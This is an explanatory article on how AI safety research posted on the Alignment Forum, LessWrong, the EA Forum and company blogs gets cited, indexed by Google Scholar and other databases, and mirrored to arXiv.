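# Citing AI Safety Research Published on Forums, Company Blogs and Research Websites

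## What makes a piece of research citable, and where does AI safety research appear?

AI safety research is the study of how to build and run AI systems so that they do no serious harm, including harm their makers never intended. Citations let readers check a claim and trace an idea to its source, and universities and funders consider them when judging researchers. Citation conventions developed around journals, books and conference papers, but much AI safety research appears elsewhere. Researchers post it on the Alignment Forum, a moderated forum for work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), and on its parent site, LessWrong. AI companies publish it on their blogs, and Anthropic's interpretability team has its own website, the Transformer Circuits thread. Some of this work later reaches a conference or a public archive, but for the rest a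 web page is the only public version.

### Four meanings of "citable"

When people call a web page hard to cite, they usually mean one of four things: readers may be unable to find it from the reference, research databases may not list it, its text may have changed since it was cited, or a reviewer, editor or supervisor may reject it as a source.

Forum posts are easy to find as long as the link works, and the forums are free to read, unlike many journals. But a post lacks a permanent label that stays the same when its web address changes. The most common label of this kind is the DOI (digital object identifier), a string of characters that a publisher registers with a central service. If the publisher moves the document, it updates the register and old references still work.

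Citation indexes, such as Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, record documents and the references between them. A work's citation count is the number of documents in an index that refer to it. References that the index fails to match to the work are not counted, so dozens of papers can link to a forum post and add little to its author's citation total.

Preprints, which are papers released before peer review or without it, are the natural comparison when stability is a concern. Most machine learning preprints go to arXiv, a free server that gives each paper a number and keeps every uploaded version, so a reader can open the text as it stood when somebody cited it. LessWrong also saves revisions of posts, and still does so under the editor introduced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, but a post's ordinary address leads to the latest text.

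Acceptance depends largely on peer review, in which researchers who had no part in the work read it and advise on whether to publish it. Journals organise this in most sciences, but in machine learning the big annual conferences do, and a paper at one of them has the same standing as a journal article in other fields. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted a combined 3,669 papers in 2020 and 12,319 in 2025. Authors often post their papers on arXiv months before the conference decides whether to accept them.

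A source can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed work. It therefore excludes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it acknowledges that these are "central platforms for discussing AI safety topics within certain communities". It also excludes arXiv, even though a preprint there has a permanent number and a stable text.

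Other gatekeepers are less strict, or at least less predictable. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a student writing a dissertation on AI and law asked how to justify using LessWrong. One person replied that some posts resemble white papers or textbook chapters and others resemble news reports, so the student would have to justify each post rather than the site as a whole. Another person had cited LessWrong as a blog, which is a category in the reference manager Zotero.

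### The places of publication

The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum. The EA Forum wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the Alignment Forum's test version to 10 July 2018 and its official launch to 29 October 2018. The LessWrong team runs the forum, which shares a database with LessWrong, and every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong. Each post therefore has two addresses from the start, and a third on GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer for the same material.

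Not everybody can post directly on the forum. Its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the number of members who could at about 50 to 100 in 2021. Others can submit a post and wait for a decision, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it. The FAQ also lists "distributed rating of quality" among the advantages of a forum and equates it with peer review. The comparison is loose, because readers vote after publication and the *LessWrong FAQ* asks them to upvote whatever they want to see more of. Votes from users who already have high scores also count for more. A high score is decent evidence that regular users valued a post, but weaker evidence that anyone checked the proofs or the code.

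A post on either site has a date, a comment thread and an author, sometimes identified only by a username, but no ready-made citation. In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer asked for a tool to produce one, and guessed that policy reports ignore research on the forums partly because no such tool exists. A developer replied that he would review and accept the code if somebody wrote it. Another participant thought a title, a link and the authors' names would be enough without a DOI, and that usernames were the harder problem.

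Other websites have had such tools for some time. A mathematics wiki, in nLab's *Journal of Homotopy and Related Structures*, supplies an entry for the current version of the page in BibTeX, the file format in which many technical authors keep their references. The blog template behind FoPt 2026's *a post that can be cited* (2024) prints both a plain citation and a BibTeX entry once the writer sets a single option to "true". (The entry describes the blog post as a journal article, which is generous.)

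The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also hosts AI safety research. Its posts have dates, comments and usernames, much as on LessWrong. Its wiki pages have an unusually full version history. The history of the entry on the Alignment Forum, for example, lists ten numbered versions between December 2020 and March 2022, each with its editor's name.

Company blogs follow no common pattern, which makes their research harder to collect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted 80 safety papers from three companies, using a program to collect papers from arXiv but searching the companies' websites by hand. The names on company work vary too. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) credits one Anthropic item to the "Anthropic Safeguards Research Team" and another to "abhayesian et al.", where "abhayesian" is a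 username. The review also found that much of OpenAI's public safety work now sits inside system cards, the long documents that the company issues with new models.

The Transformer Circuits thread looks more like a journal. Its papers name their authors, give a date and end with a suggested citation, and the team publishes shorter updates alongside them. Personal sites vary in which citation details their owners provide.

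### How much there is

The most detailed census is now several years old. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, gathered texts from forums, blogs, arXiv, books, wikis and interview transcripts. They took the forum posts for their analysis on 21 March 2022. The three largest groups of alignment research in their corpus were these:

| Source | Items | How the team chose them |
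|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | 2,138 | All posts except those tagged as events |
| Blogs and personal sites | 1,326 | Articles from 14 sites that the team judged relevant |
| arXiv | 707 | Picked by hand, starting from existing bibliographies |

The team included nearly everything from the forum but only a selection from arXiv, so the three-to-one ratio of forum posts to arXiv papers doesn't show how much research appears in each. The blog figure is even more uneven, with 479 items from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, and 278 from Qualia Computing, a blog mostly about consciousness.

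The number of arXiv papers Kirchner and colleagues found fell sharply after 2019 while the forum kept growing, and they suspected that they had missed recent papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish their 707 papers from the other papers these cited, then ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section. It picked out 4,621 papers, more than twice the forum's total, and the decline disappeared. They called the decline spurious in the shorter forum version of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*.

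The larger figure is also uncertain. The classifier scored 0.75 on a standard measure, which means that when given one alignment paper and one other paper, it ranked them correctly about three times in four. None of these figures measures quality. A short note and a hundred-page paper each count as one item, and the team remarked on how uneven the material was. The more useful finding is that theoretical work tended to go to the forum and applied work to arXiv, so a reference list without forum posts would have lost more of the theory.

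Newer counts exist, but none repeats the 2022 comparison. The successor to Kirchner's corpus, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, has 14,271 items and draws on the Transformer Circuits thread and OpenAI's research pages as well as the forums. Arb Research's *Methodology* for the 2025 review reports that the team collected about 3,300 candidate links from arXiv, the forums, blogs and newsletters, and kept about 800. The 2024 edition had about 300. The reviewers attribute the increase to both growth in the field and a more thorough search.

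Literature searches that follow citations can easily miss forum work. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built with such a search. Its author started with about 350 papers, gathered roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of them, and used an AI model to pick out the ones about safety. The resulting database contains nearly 4,000 papers. The author acknowledged that this method under-represents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv copy.

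AI safety research has probably moved towards arXiv since 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that the number of arXiv papers on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. These counts come from keyword searches, which are rough, but the choice of keywords is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

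### One post, cited three ways

Raymond Arnold announced the test version of the Alignment Forum in a post on LessWrong, in the database that the two sites now share. Cited as a bare link, the post looks like this after the name of the site:

`/posts/JiMAMNAb55Qq24nES/announcing-alignmentforum-org-beta`

Readers can click the link on a screen, but on paper they have to copy its seventeen arbitrary characters. The link doesn't include the author or date, so if it stops working, readers can search only for the hyphenated title in it.

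A BibTeX entry can supply most of what is missing. The type "misc" is the format's catch-all for anything that is not an article, a book or another standard kind of publication:

```
@misc{arnold2018,
  author = {Arnold, Raymond},
  title  = {Announcing {AlignmentForum.org} Beta},
  year   = {2018},
  url    = {(address of the post)}
}
```

This version omits the day, the month and the name of the site. It can also omit the address, because BibTeX's original styles don't print the "url" field. Authors have worked around that in different ways. Patel (2026), in *Academic citations*, wanted a suggested citation for his own programming tutorials and found four competing entry types for web pages. Some recommendations put the address under "url" and others put it under "howpublished" or "note".

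A full reference can follow the pattern for blog and Substack posts in The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources*:

> Raymond Arnold, "Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta," *LessWrong*, July 10, 2018, (address of the post).

Now a reader can find the post by author, title, site or date even if the link fails, but the reference still does not identify which version Arnold's reader saw.

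Published references often fall short of this. Kirchner and colleagues cite this post and date it 2022, four years late. They give the same year for all six forum posts they link to, apparently because that is when they looked them up. They cite another well-known post, Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", with the right year but no link. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a title, link, year and access date for one post, but lists its author as "Alignment Forum" rather than naming whoever wrote it.

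Such mistakes can still occur when a paper is on arXiv. Kirchner's team asked people who use their data to cite the arXiv manuscript instead of the forum post. The page for the successor dataset repeats that request but misspells one author's name and gives an arXiv number that cannot exist. The number begins with 2022, and because the first four digits of an arXiv number give the year and month, the year would be 2020 and the month 22.

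## How do Google Scholar and other indexes find and count web-only work?

*Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed faculty at the world's ten highest-ranked universities and found that most consider citations when they judge candidates for jobs or promotion. Over 60% of those who do so get the numbers from Google Scholar. Faculty in computing and the social sciences rely on it more than natural scientists do. People who look at an AI safety researcher's citation count will therefore usually be looking at Scholar's.

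Google Scholar can list a web-only work in two ways. Its software may fetch the page and extract the title, author and date, in which case the search result links to the page. Or it may find the work in another document's reference list and create an entry from that reference alone. These entries have no link, and "[CITATION]" appears before the title. Monperrus, in *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, quotes Google's explanation that these are articles which other scholarly articles mention but which Google has not found online. This suits old books, and Katherine Hooker, answering a question for Southwestern University's library in 2017, described it as a way for works that exist only offline to appear in searches. A forum post with such an entry is online and free, but Scholar has failed to connect the reference with the page.

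### What Google asks of a website

Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* lists the requirements for a full entry. Google wrote them with journals, university repositories and academics' home pages in mind, and forum posts meet some of them largely by chance.

Google's crawler (a program that follows links and downloads what it finds) first has to reach the article. Google recommends that every article be within ten plain links of the homepage, and that sites with thousands of papers list them by date. For sites with more than a hundred thousand papers, it also asks for a page listing only the last two weeks' additions. One participant in Yalvacer's thread put the number of LessWrong posts, including those on the old site, at about a hundred thousand. Articles are harder for the crawler to find if menus run on JavaScript, the code that a browser executes after loading a page.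 This is a risk for any forum whose front page loads older posts at the press of a button, but a plain archive by date removes it. Interactive articles are usually one link away from an index page, so they are easy to reach, but one that carries the data for its own figures can exceed Scholar's limit of 5 MB per file.

Google also requires that a site "consist primarily of scholarly articles", meaning papers, technical reports, dissertations, and drafts or abstracts of these. It excludes news, magazine articles, book reviews and editorials. On a plain reading, LessWrong doesn't meet this requirement because it publishes book reviews, fiction and event notices alongside research. A company blog that mixes research with product announcements may not meet it either. The Transformer Circuits thread easily meets it, and the Alignment Forum probably does.

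In *what are the requirements for being citable*, a LessWrong discussion from around the time of the site's review of its 2018 posts, one participant made the same distinction, doubting that LessWrong could qualify but thinking that the Alignment Forum might. Gwern Branwen, who writes the website gwern.net, replied that Scholar is only an automated scraper and can't be selective. Scholar's behavior has fit Branwen's description better than Google's wording. It has indexed posts from both the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, and Ibrahim and colleagues got it to index AI-generated papers credited to a made-up author. Google can use the rule to leave a site out, but there is little sign that anybody enforces it page by page.

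Visitors must then be able to see the full text or the complete abstract without signing in, dismissing a pop-up, clicking or scrolling. Forum posts are free to read and start near the top of the page, so they generally meet this requirement, especially if the author opens with a summary. An interactive article can fail if it opens with a large figure that pushes the abstract off the screen. This rule is also less strict in practice than in writing, as Monperrus has seen many indexed pages with no abstract.

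Each paper also needs its own URL. Google Scholar cannot effectively index several abstracts on one page, or one paper whose sections are in separate files. Web-only research often breaks this rule. Forum authors often publish a long project as a sequence of posts, and an index will treat each post as a separate work, which splits the citations. If a research team puts a month's short results on a single page, that page can have at most one entry, so Scholar won't record citations to the individual results. Posts that appear on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum should cause less trouble because, according to Monperrus, Scholar groups copies with very similar content as one work, even when they are on different domains.

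### The three required fields

Once Google Scholar's software has the page, it has to identify the work's title, authors and date. The most reliable way to supply these is with bibliographic meta tags, which are lines in the page's HTML that readers don't see. The tags must include a title, the full name of at least the first author, and a year. If any of these is missing, the software processes the page as though it had no tags.

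For Raymond Arnold's announcement of the Alignment Forum, the tags would be:

```
<meta name="citation_title"
      content="Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta">
<meta name="citation_author" content="Arnold, Raymond">
<meta name="citation_publication_date" content="2018/7/10">
```

The title field should contain only the post's title, not the site's name. Each author gets a separate author tag. The date should be the one that other papers would cite, which for a forum post is the day it first appeared. There are also tags for journals, conferences, theses and technical reports, but none for the name of a forum or blog.

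A forum can add tags to every page and still lose citations for members who write under pseudonyms, unless it also lets them give a name for citation. For example, Arnold posts on LessWrong as "Raemon". A script that filled in the author field from the account name would write "Raemon", and Scholar would accept it. But a paper that cites "Arnold" would then differ from Scholar's record of the post, and Google warns that references may fail to match when the details differ.

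How much work it takes to add the metadata tags depends on who controls the site's code. Fenner (2023), in *Collecting metadata for science blog posts*, calls them "a lot of work" for science blogs, because ordinary blogging platforms don't really support them. Branwen, in *what are the requirements for being citable*, thought a site could generate them automatically from titles and usernames it already stores. LessWrong's developers control the site's code, so they could add the tags to every post, including old ones, with one change. Someone who writes about alignment on a hosted blog depends on the hosting company to add them.

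### Pages without tags, and the reference list

If a page has no tags, the software uses the page's appearance instead. The title has to be the largest text at the top of the page, or be marked in the HTML as a main heading. The authors' names should come directly before or after the title, in type smaller than the title but larger than all other text, including section headings. An unpublished paper should also show its full date on a separate line.

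Forum pages tend to format the title in a way that Google Scholar's software can recognize, but not the other details. The author's name usually appears in small type next to the date, score and number of comments, while the section headings are much larger. Google Scholar warns that its software may mistake larger text elsewhere on the page for the title or authors, and that such a mistake can keep a paper out of the index. For interactive articles, the result depends on the page's design, because the software can't extract a title that appears only as part of an opening graphic.

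Finally, the software looks for the works that the article itself cites. It needs a heading such as "References" or "Bibliography" on its own line, followed by a numbered list of formal citations with no commentary mixed in. Forum writers mostly cite by linking a few words in the middle of a sentence, which leaves the software no list to process. When one forum post builds on another, Scholar will therefore probably record no citation, even if it has indexed both. Much of the discussion in AI alignment has taken place between forum posts, and citation counts leave it out. Scholar can record more of the citations in interactive articles written in the academic style, because these usually end with a proper bibliography.

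Following all of these rules does not guarantee that Scholar will index a work. Google recommends that journals running their own websites use Open Journal Systems, a free program that adds the tags automatically. But in the support thread *Google Scholar is not picking up articles*, the program's makers tell users that they have no special insight into how Scholar operates and cannot fix its systemic problems. Monperrus warns that his own advice is guesswork, and that Google's guidelines don't seem to describe what Scholar's software actually does.

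A simpler option for individual authors is to save the post as a PDF, with the title in large type, the authors below it and a bibliography at the end, then put the file on a personal website and link to it. Google expects Scholar to find such files within several weeks. A participant in *what are the requirements for being citable* suggested that LessWrong export posts to PDF automatically for this purpose, and another recommended PhilPapers, a philosophy archive whose entries also appear in Scholar. PhilPapers had brought the second participant more visibility but no more citations. Putting a copy on arXiv also gets a post into Scholar.

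### How gwern.net and the forums got in

Branwen added tags to gwern.net in the week before that discussion, not knowing whether they would help. Branwen later listed ten tags, copied from the physicist Michael Nielsen's websites, that seemed to have got the site into Scholar, but did not know which of them mattered.

Google's guidelines require three of the ten tags, those for title, author and date. Five others only control how a link looks when shared on social media. The remaining two concern the full text and do not appear in the guidelines, and Scholar's support staff have told Monperrus that one of them is not officially supported. So the three required tags were probably enough. Branwen's list contains no PDF tag, so the case also counts against a claim that Monperrus passes on from another developer, that Scholar ignores tags on pages with no PDF version.

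Nobody seems to have planned for Google Scholar to list EA Forum posts. Slattery (2022), in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, noticed on 9 November that Scholar was returning posts from the forum with the wrong titles. In the replies, a participant who had cited EA Forum posts in academic articles thought that Scholar was finding them through such citations. Another, who worked in search-engine optimisation, thought that Scholar had fetched the pages and, finding no tags, guessed the titles from the HTML.

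The second explanation fits the evidence better. An entry built from a reference would normally have the title that the citing author typed, which is usually right. The same participant also found about 48 posts by searching Scholar for pages at the forum's address, and an entry created from a reference alone has no address to find. Citations may still have led Scholar to the pages. The participant's claim that Google also counts links from other websites as citations is less convincing, because Google's guidelines describe only the extraction of formal references from a bibliography.

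The figure of 48 is weak evidence of how many posts Scholar had. Google advises against measuring coverage with a "site:" search, in which "site:" is followed by an address. The search counts only works whose main version is on that site, and the total is usually estimated from a small part of the index. Still, incorrect titles could lead to a low number. Google explains that when its software mistakes a website's name for the title of each of its papers, the papers all appear to have the same title, and Scholar often discards such documents as duplicates.

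JP Addison, who worked on the forum's code, considered adding the tags but worried that Google might treat them as spam, since most of the forum's content isn't academic. The search specialist was more than 90% confident that Google would ignore whatever it didn't want, but couldn't point to a source for this. Addison wrote on 13 November that he was happy to put the change live, and the thread ends the next day with no confirmation that he did. If he had done so at once, the existing entries might have kept their wrong titles until the summer of 2023, because Scholar usually takes six to nine months to update an existing record.

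Alignment Forum posts appeared in Scholar earlier. A participant in Slattery's thread remarked that they had been visible there "for some time", and in the LessWrong discussion about being citable, an author said he had found at least one of his. Scholar listed no citations for it, so he thought it had probably been included because of its formatting. It is less clear whether Scholar indexed LessWrong itself. A participant in Slattery's thread searched for "less wrong" and saw no posts, but this was a poor test because those are common English words. In Yalvacer's later thread, participants still discussed tags for Scholar as something LessWrong might add. Yalvacer wondered whether to tag only posts that the site's editors had picked. Another participant saw no harm in tagging everything, since Scholar already handles hundreds of millions of documents.

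Anyone can check whether the forum currently supplies tags by opening a post, viewing the page's source and searching it for "citation_title". Google recommends checking Scholar's coverage by searching for the exact titles of several dozen posts. The percentage found is a rough estimate, but it is more useful than a "site:" count.

### One hundred citations in three places

Even when Google Scholar indexes a post, it may not recognize that different citations refer to it. Papers cite forum posts inconsistently, sometimes giving the site's name in place of the author's or the wrong year, and the matching software can turn each variant into a separate entry, dividing the post's citations among them.

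Suppose Jane Smith publishes a forum post under a username and 100 papers cite it. Of these, 55 name her as Jane Smith and give the full title, 30 give "Alignment Forum" as the author, and 15 give her username and a shortened title. Scholar creates three entries, but only the one with her real name appears on her Scholar profile, the public page that lists an author's works and citation totals. She has also written four ordinary papers, with 40, 20, 9 and 5 citations.

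Her profile shows a total of 129 citations (55 + 40 + 20 + 9 + 5). It also shows her h-index, the largest number h for which h of her works have at least h citations each. All five works have at least five citations, so her h-index is 5.

Smith now searches for the two missing entries and adds them. Her total rises to 174, and her h-index rises to 6, because she now seems to have seven works, six of them with nine or more citations. She then merges the three entries for the post, as she should:

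| State of the profile | Citations shown for the post | Total citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the main entry | 55 | 129 | 5 |
| Variants added but not merged | 55, 30 and 15 | 174 | 6 |
| Variants merged | 100 | 174 | 5 |

Before she made any changes, her profile was missing 45% of the post's citations and about 26% of her total. The missing citations barely affected her h-index, which rose only while the record was wrong. A researcher whose reputation rests on one much-cited post therefore has good reason to merge entries, but doing so will do little for their h-index.

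To merge versions, the author opens their profile, chooses the option to add articles, searches for stray versions, ticks them and selects "merge", then picks which version to display. This also works when a blog post has later become a paper and both have citations. Branwen does this periodically, and also goes through Scholar's results for "gwern" by hand to find papers that use the site's datasets. But only a profile's owner can merge its entries, so citations stay scattered for authors without a profile. Merging also can't recover references that Scholar never extracted. If another 20 papers link to Smith's post in a footnote but leave it out of their bibliographies, Scholar probably won't count any of those citations.

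Google Scholar can also miss formal references. In *A note on notes*, Cames van Batenburg (2026) complains that it permanently misses important citations to published mathematics. He suspects, but had not yet tested, that the format of the citing paper's bibliography is sometimes to blame, for instance when it gives only an arXiv link and no DOI. If he is right, Scholar is even more likely to miss citations to a forum post, which has neither a DOI nor an arXiv number.

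### Other indexes

The main alternatives to Google Scholar differ in whether they list web pages and in how they handle references to works they don't list.

OpenAlex is a free database that began in 2022 and took over part of its data from a discontinued Microsoft index. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, counted 271.3 million works in it in November 2025. When a work cites a document that OpenAlex has no record of, the database drops the reference. In Borrego and Urbano's example, OpenAlex kept five of an article's nine references. It lost the references to three US Department of Education documents and a book, even though it had a record of the book. They also report a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications, for which OpenAlex held 586 million references, about 19% fewer than the 725 million in Web of Science. Citations to web pages can account for only part of that gap,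 because OpenAlex gets much of its data from publishers, some of which supply incomplete records.

OpenAlex does include some informal work, though. It has more than 1.7 million library guides, and one of its heavily cited records is the manual for the programming language R. A forum post could also have a record if somebody registered it with one of the services that supply OpenAlex.

The largest of these services is Crossref, a nonprofit that registers DOIs for academic publishers and collects the reference lists they send in. Citation counts based on Crossref match one DOI to another, so they cannot include citations to a post without a DOI. Science blogs can get DOIs for their posts through an archive called Rogue Scholar. When Fenner described it in October 2023, it covered more than 50 blogs. It took titles, authors and dates from the feeds that blogs already produce for subscribers,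 so bloggers did not have to add any tags. It also searched each post for a reference section and sent the contents to Crossref, but had managed this for only about 10% of posts. Trying the same with a forum would run into the problem of in-text links again.

Web of Science and Scopus, the two big commercial databases, choose which publications to cover and don't list forum posts, but they keep a better record of citations to them than OpenAlex does. Borrego and Urbano explain that when a paper in either database cites a document the database doesn't cover, the reference is stored as a secondary entry. Ordinary searches don't return these entries, but they still identify the citation. A patient librarian could therefore count a forum post's citations in Web of Science but not in OpenAlex. The count would be low because it would leave out citations from preprints and other web pages. A comparison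 by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some idea of the difference. They looked up a handful of ordinary researchers in both Google Scholar and Scopus and found on average 43% fewer citations in Scopus for the same year.

Semantic Scholar, a free index from the Allen Institute for AI, tends to update faster than Google Scholar, which makes it useful for citation counts on a CV. However, it misses more citations to blog posts and code repositories.

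| Index | Does it list the post itself? | What happens to a reference if it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Sometimes | It often becomes a citation-only entry |
| Semantic Scholar | Seldom | It is more likely to disappear than in Google Scholar |
| OpenAlex | Only if a supplier such as Crossref has a record | It disappears |
| Crossref | Only if the post has a Crossref DOI | The citing paper's record may keep it, but the post gets no count |
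| Web of Science and Scopus | No | It stays as a secondary entry |

Scholar is the most favourable of these indexes to web-only work because it includes nearly anything, but this also makes its numbers the least trustworthy.

### Citations that shouldn't count

Some of the excess is accidental. Cames van Batenburg uploaded a copy of his doctoral thesis to his personal website, and a few weeks later Scholar listed it as a new document, giving every paper the thesis cites a second citation. Scholar is supposed to recognise copies but missed this one. Forum posts with several addresses could in principle inflate counts in the same way, but the effect is probably small because few of them have a bibliography that Scholar can process.

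Profiles can also fill up with other people's work. Times Higher Education's *Google Scholar’s citation errors skew h-index leaderboards* (2025) describes a British professor of education who ranked highly in educational leadership mainly because of papers on nuclear physics. Selahattin Turan, a Turkish scholar, topped the same ranking with more than 80,000 citations to a research guide he had only translated. He corrected his profile when the magazine contacted him. Shared surnames cause most of these errors, which an unusual username would at least help to avoid.

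Google Scholar citation counts are easy to inflate deliberately. In *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), researchers put fake documents citing a research group's entire output on a personal website, and the group's citation counts went up. A decade later, Ibrahim and colleagues invented a scientist at a nonexistent university. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news, which cited only one another, and uploaded them to Authorea, OSF and ResearchGate. arXiv was the only server they tried where they could not set up an account. Scholar soon listed the invented scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which made him the 36th most cited person on the site in the field of "Fake News".

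Some of the 20 papers also cited nonexistent works attributed to the same scientist. Scholar created entries for those too and added their citations to his total. Many forum posts appear in Scholar only because it creates entries from references in this way. A citation-only entry therefore shows only that somebody wrote a reference, not that Scholar's software has found the post or that the post exists.

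Authorea deleted the account and its articles after two weeks, but Scholar kept counting the references in them. Ibrahim and colleagues also examined five real authors with suspicious profiles and found that 32% of the articles citing them were no longer on the servers that had hosted them, though Scholar still counted those citations. This can help honest authors, because a citation from a blog that has since closed may stay in their total, but nobody can open the citing document to check it.

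Google has done little about citation manipulation. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, traced a service that offered 100 citations for $300. The service used two fake journals containing 385 articles in total, typically with about 80 references each. Many of the articles had reached Scholar through PhilPapers, which removed them all within days of his post. Google had still not removed citations from a different set of fake papers that Richardson and others had exposed a year earlier.

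Crossref-based counts can also be manipulated. Borrego and Urbano cite an investigation of three journals from one publisher, which found that at least 9% of the references registered with Crossref did not appear in the published articles. The publisher had slipped them into the data it sent to Crossref, and the extra citations spread to other databases that rely on Crossref.

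## Can a forum post be put on arXiv?

Many forum posts can go on arXiv if they report original research and the author rewrites them as papers. An author can mirror a post by putting a second version on a server such as arXiv while the original stays online. This gives the work a permanent identifier, a stable text and a place in Google Scholar. But arXiv's moderators reject some good work without giving reasons, and since October 2025 arXiv has tightened its rules, mostly affecting newcomers, essays and literature surveys.

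### The case for moving posts to arXiv

In August 2022 the researcher Jan Brauner urged people who write on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum to also put their more substantial work on arXiv. Papers on arXiv appear in Google Scholar searches and reach more readers through newsletters and recommendation tools that draw on arXiv. Other researchers can also see the citations these papers receive. Brauner expected citations to lead to more citations, since people are more likely to read a paper that others have cited, and some of them will then cite it.

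He was less sure that putting a post on arXiv also gives its author a firmer claim to the idea. If other researchers think forum posts don't count, somebody could add a little to one and present all of it as their own contribution. He also thought a machine learning paper looks more credible if it cites arXiv rather than a forum.

Brauner did not want everything moved, and said that most LessWrong posts should stay off arXiv. His examples of work that belonged there included Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which reached arXiv more than a year after it first came out, and Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, which had not. (One reply pointed out that some authors avoid publicity on purpose, because they fear speeding up AI development.)

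One sceptic thought an arXiv copy was useful only for status. They argued that a web search on an AI safety topic already brings up the forums first, and that a web page is easier to search and browse than a PDF. That is fair for readers who use an ordinary search engine, but not for people who search academic databases. Another participant, who had summarised evidence for companies and governments as a research consultant, said that searches for that work almost always left out anything not listed in Google Scholar or the publication repositories. A third saw some value in sharing an argument with outsiders without also announcing membership of "a somewhat weird group".

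The larger disagreement was about how much work it should take to put a post on arXiv. Brauner thought that preparing and submitting one could take less than an hour if all went well. David Holmes, a mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv, said that submission usually took him under 15 minutes, though his work was already written in the form of a paper. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who had put many safety papers on arXiv, suggested that a post probably shouldn't go there at all if its content took less than 300 hours to create. He reported that moderators had warned some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and he worried that a flood of weak posts would turn the moderators against the field.

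### What happened to the posts that people submitted

Neel Nanda printed his post on grokking to a PDF and uploaded it to arXiv, which rejected it. Grokking is when a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly learns the general rule. Nanda and Tom Lieberum had worked out how a small network did this for a type of arithmetic. The post should have been an easy case, since it reported this result and already had an introduction and a list of contributions.

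Most people in the discussion blamed the formatting. Hendrycks had heard that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, liked the content. Nanda paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system most technical authors use, but arXiv rejected that version too, without explanation. He gave up for the time being and concluded that mirroring took more effort than its supporters had said.

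Nanda, Lieberum, Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt later developed the research into "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability", which appeared on arXiv in January 2023 and at the ICLR conference that year. The paper had more authors and new measurements as well as a conventional structure, so it is impossible to tell which change satisfied the moderators.

Steven Byrnes had less luck with his introductory series on the safety of brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence that works on similar principles to the human brain). He hired someone to turn the posts into a single PDF. arXiv rejected it without giving a reason, so he put it on OSF, a general research repository. Byrnes guessed that the problem was the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, the lack of mathematics, or some mixture of these. The PDF's introductory purpose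 may also have counted against it. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* tells authors not to submit lecture notes that teach standard material, and textbooks are rarely accepted.

David Manheim had better results with a post by Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. The post classified the ways the law operates. Manheim pushed to make it a paper, and the two of them, with some help, spent about a hundred hours extending the argument, drawing diagrams and typesetting it. By August 2022 the arXiv version had 57 citations, seven of them from its first year.

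Another of Manheim's projects began as a post by Issa Rice about why people work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents. Rice thought the post had taken less than 20 hours to write, and logged 89 hours converting it into a paper. Manheim spent another 20 to 60. Most of the conversion time went on extra writing, figures and citations. Manheim considered these real improvements, but not the work on margins and diagram code. Even on the highest estimate, the post and paper together took under 170 hours, so Hendrycks's rule would have kept the paper off arXiv.

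Formatting doesn't fully explain which submissions arXiv accepted. It accepted a long report that Manheim's team compiled from another series of posts, though the report was not in LaTeX and its diagrams were screenshots. It also accepted another author's Word document styled to look like LaTeX. Manheim had also met no resistance when he put a paper on arXiv that he later called "poorly researched garbage".

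Nearly all of these cases come from people who replied to Brauner's proposal or updated the discussion later. Authors with a complaint or a success to report are more likely to do that than authors whose submission was uneventful, and nobody counted the unreported submissions. The cases are therefore better evidence of how much work it takes to convert a post than of how often arXiv rejects one.

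### How to submit

A new author starts by registering an account under their own name. *Policies for Format Requirements* rules out anonymous papers, and under *Identity and Affiliation* anyone who misrepresents their identity risks immediate and permanent suspension. Putting a forum username in the author field is therefore risky.

The author then picks a subject category. Hendrycks recommended "Computers and Society" for conceptual and philosophical work. For deep learning, he advised against relying on the "Artificial Intelligence" category alone and suggested machine learning, computer vision or language, depending on the content. Holmes warned against listing a paper in many categories, because each category's moderators will examine it.

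Moderators can reject a good paper because it doesn't fit the arXiv category it was submitted to. In *moderating principles* (2022), a moderator of arXiv's category for computing and language reports rejecting "some excellent papers" in formal linguistics because they contained no real computer science. Using a computer for the analysis was not enough. Alignment posts that are essentially philosophy or decision theory could be rejected for the same reason.

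The next step is endorsement, in which an established arXiv author vouches for someone submitting to a category for the first time. *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's instructions for mathematicians, describes the procedure. The submitter begins a submission, chooses a category and receives an email with a link for possible endorsers. To find an endorser, the submitter looks up related papers on arXiv and clicks a link at the bottom of each abstract to see which authors can endorse. The submitter needs only one positive endorsement.

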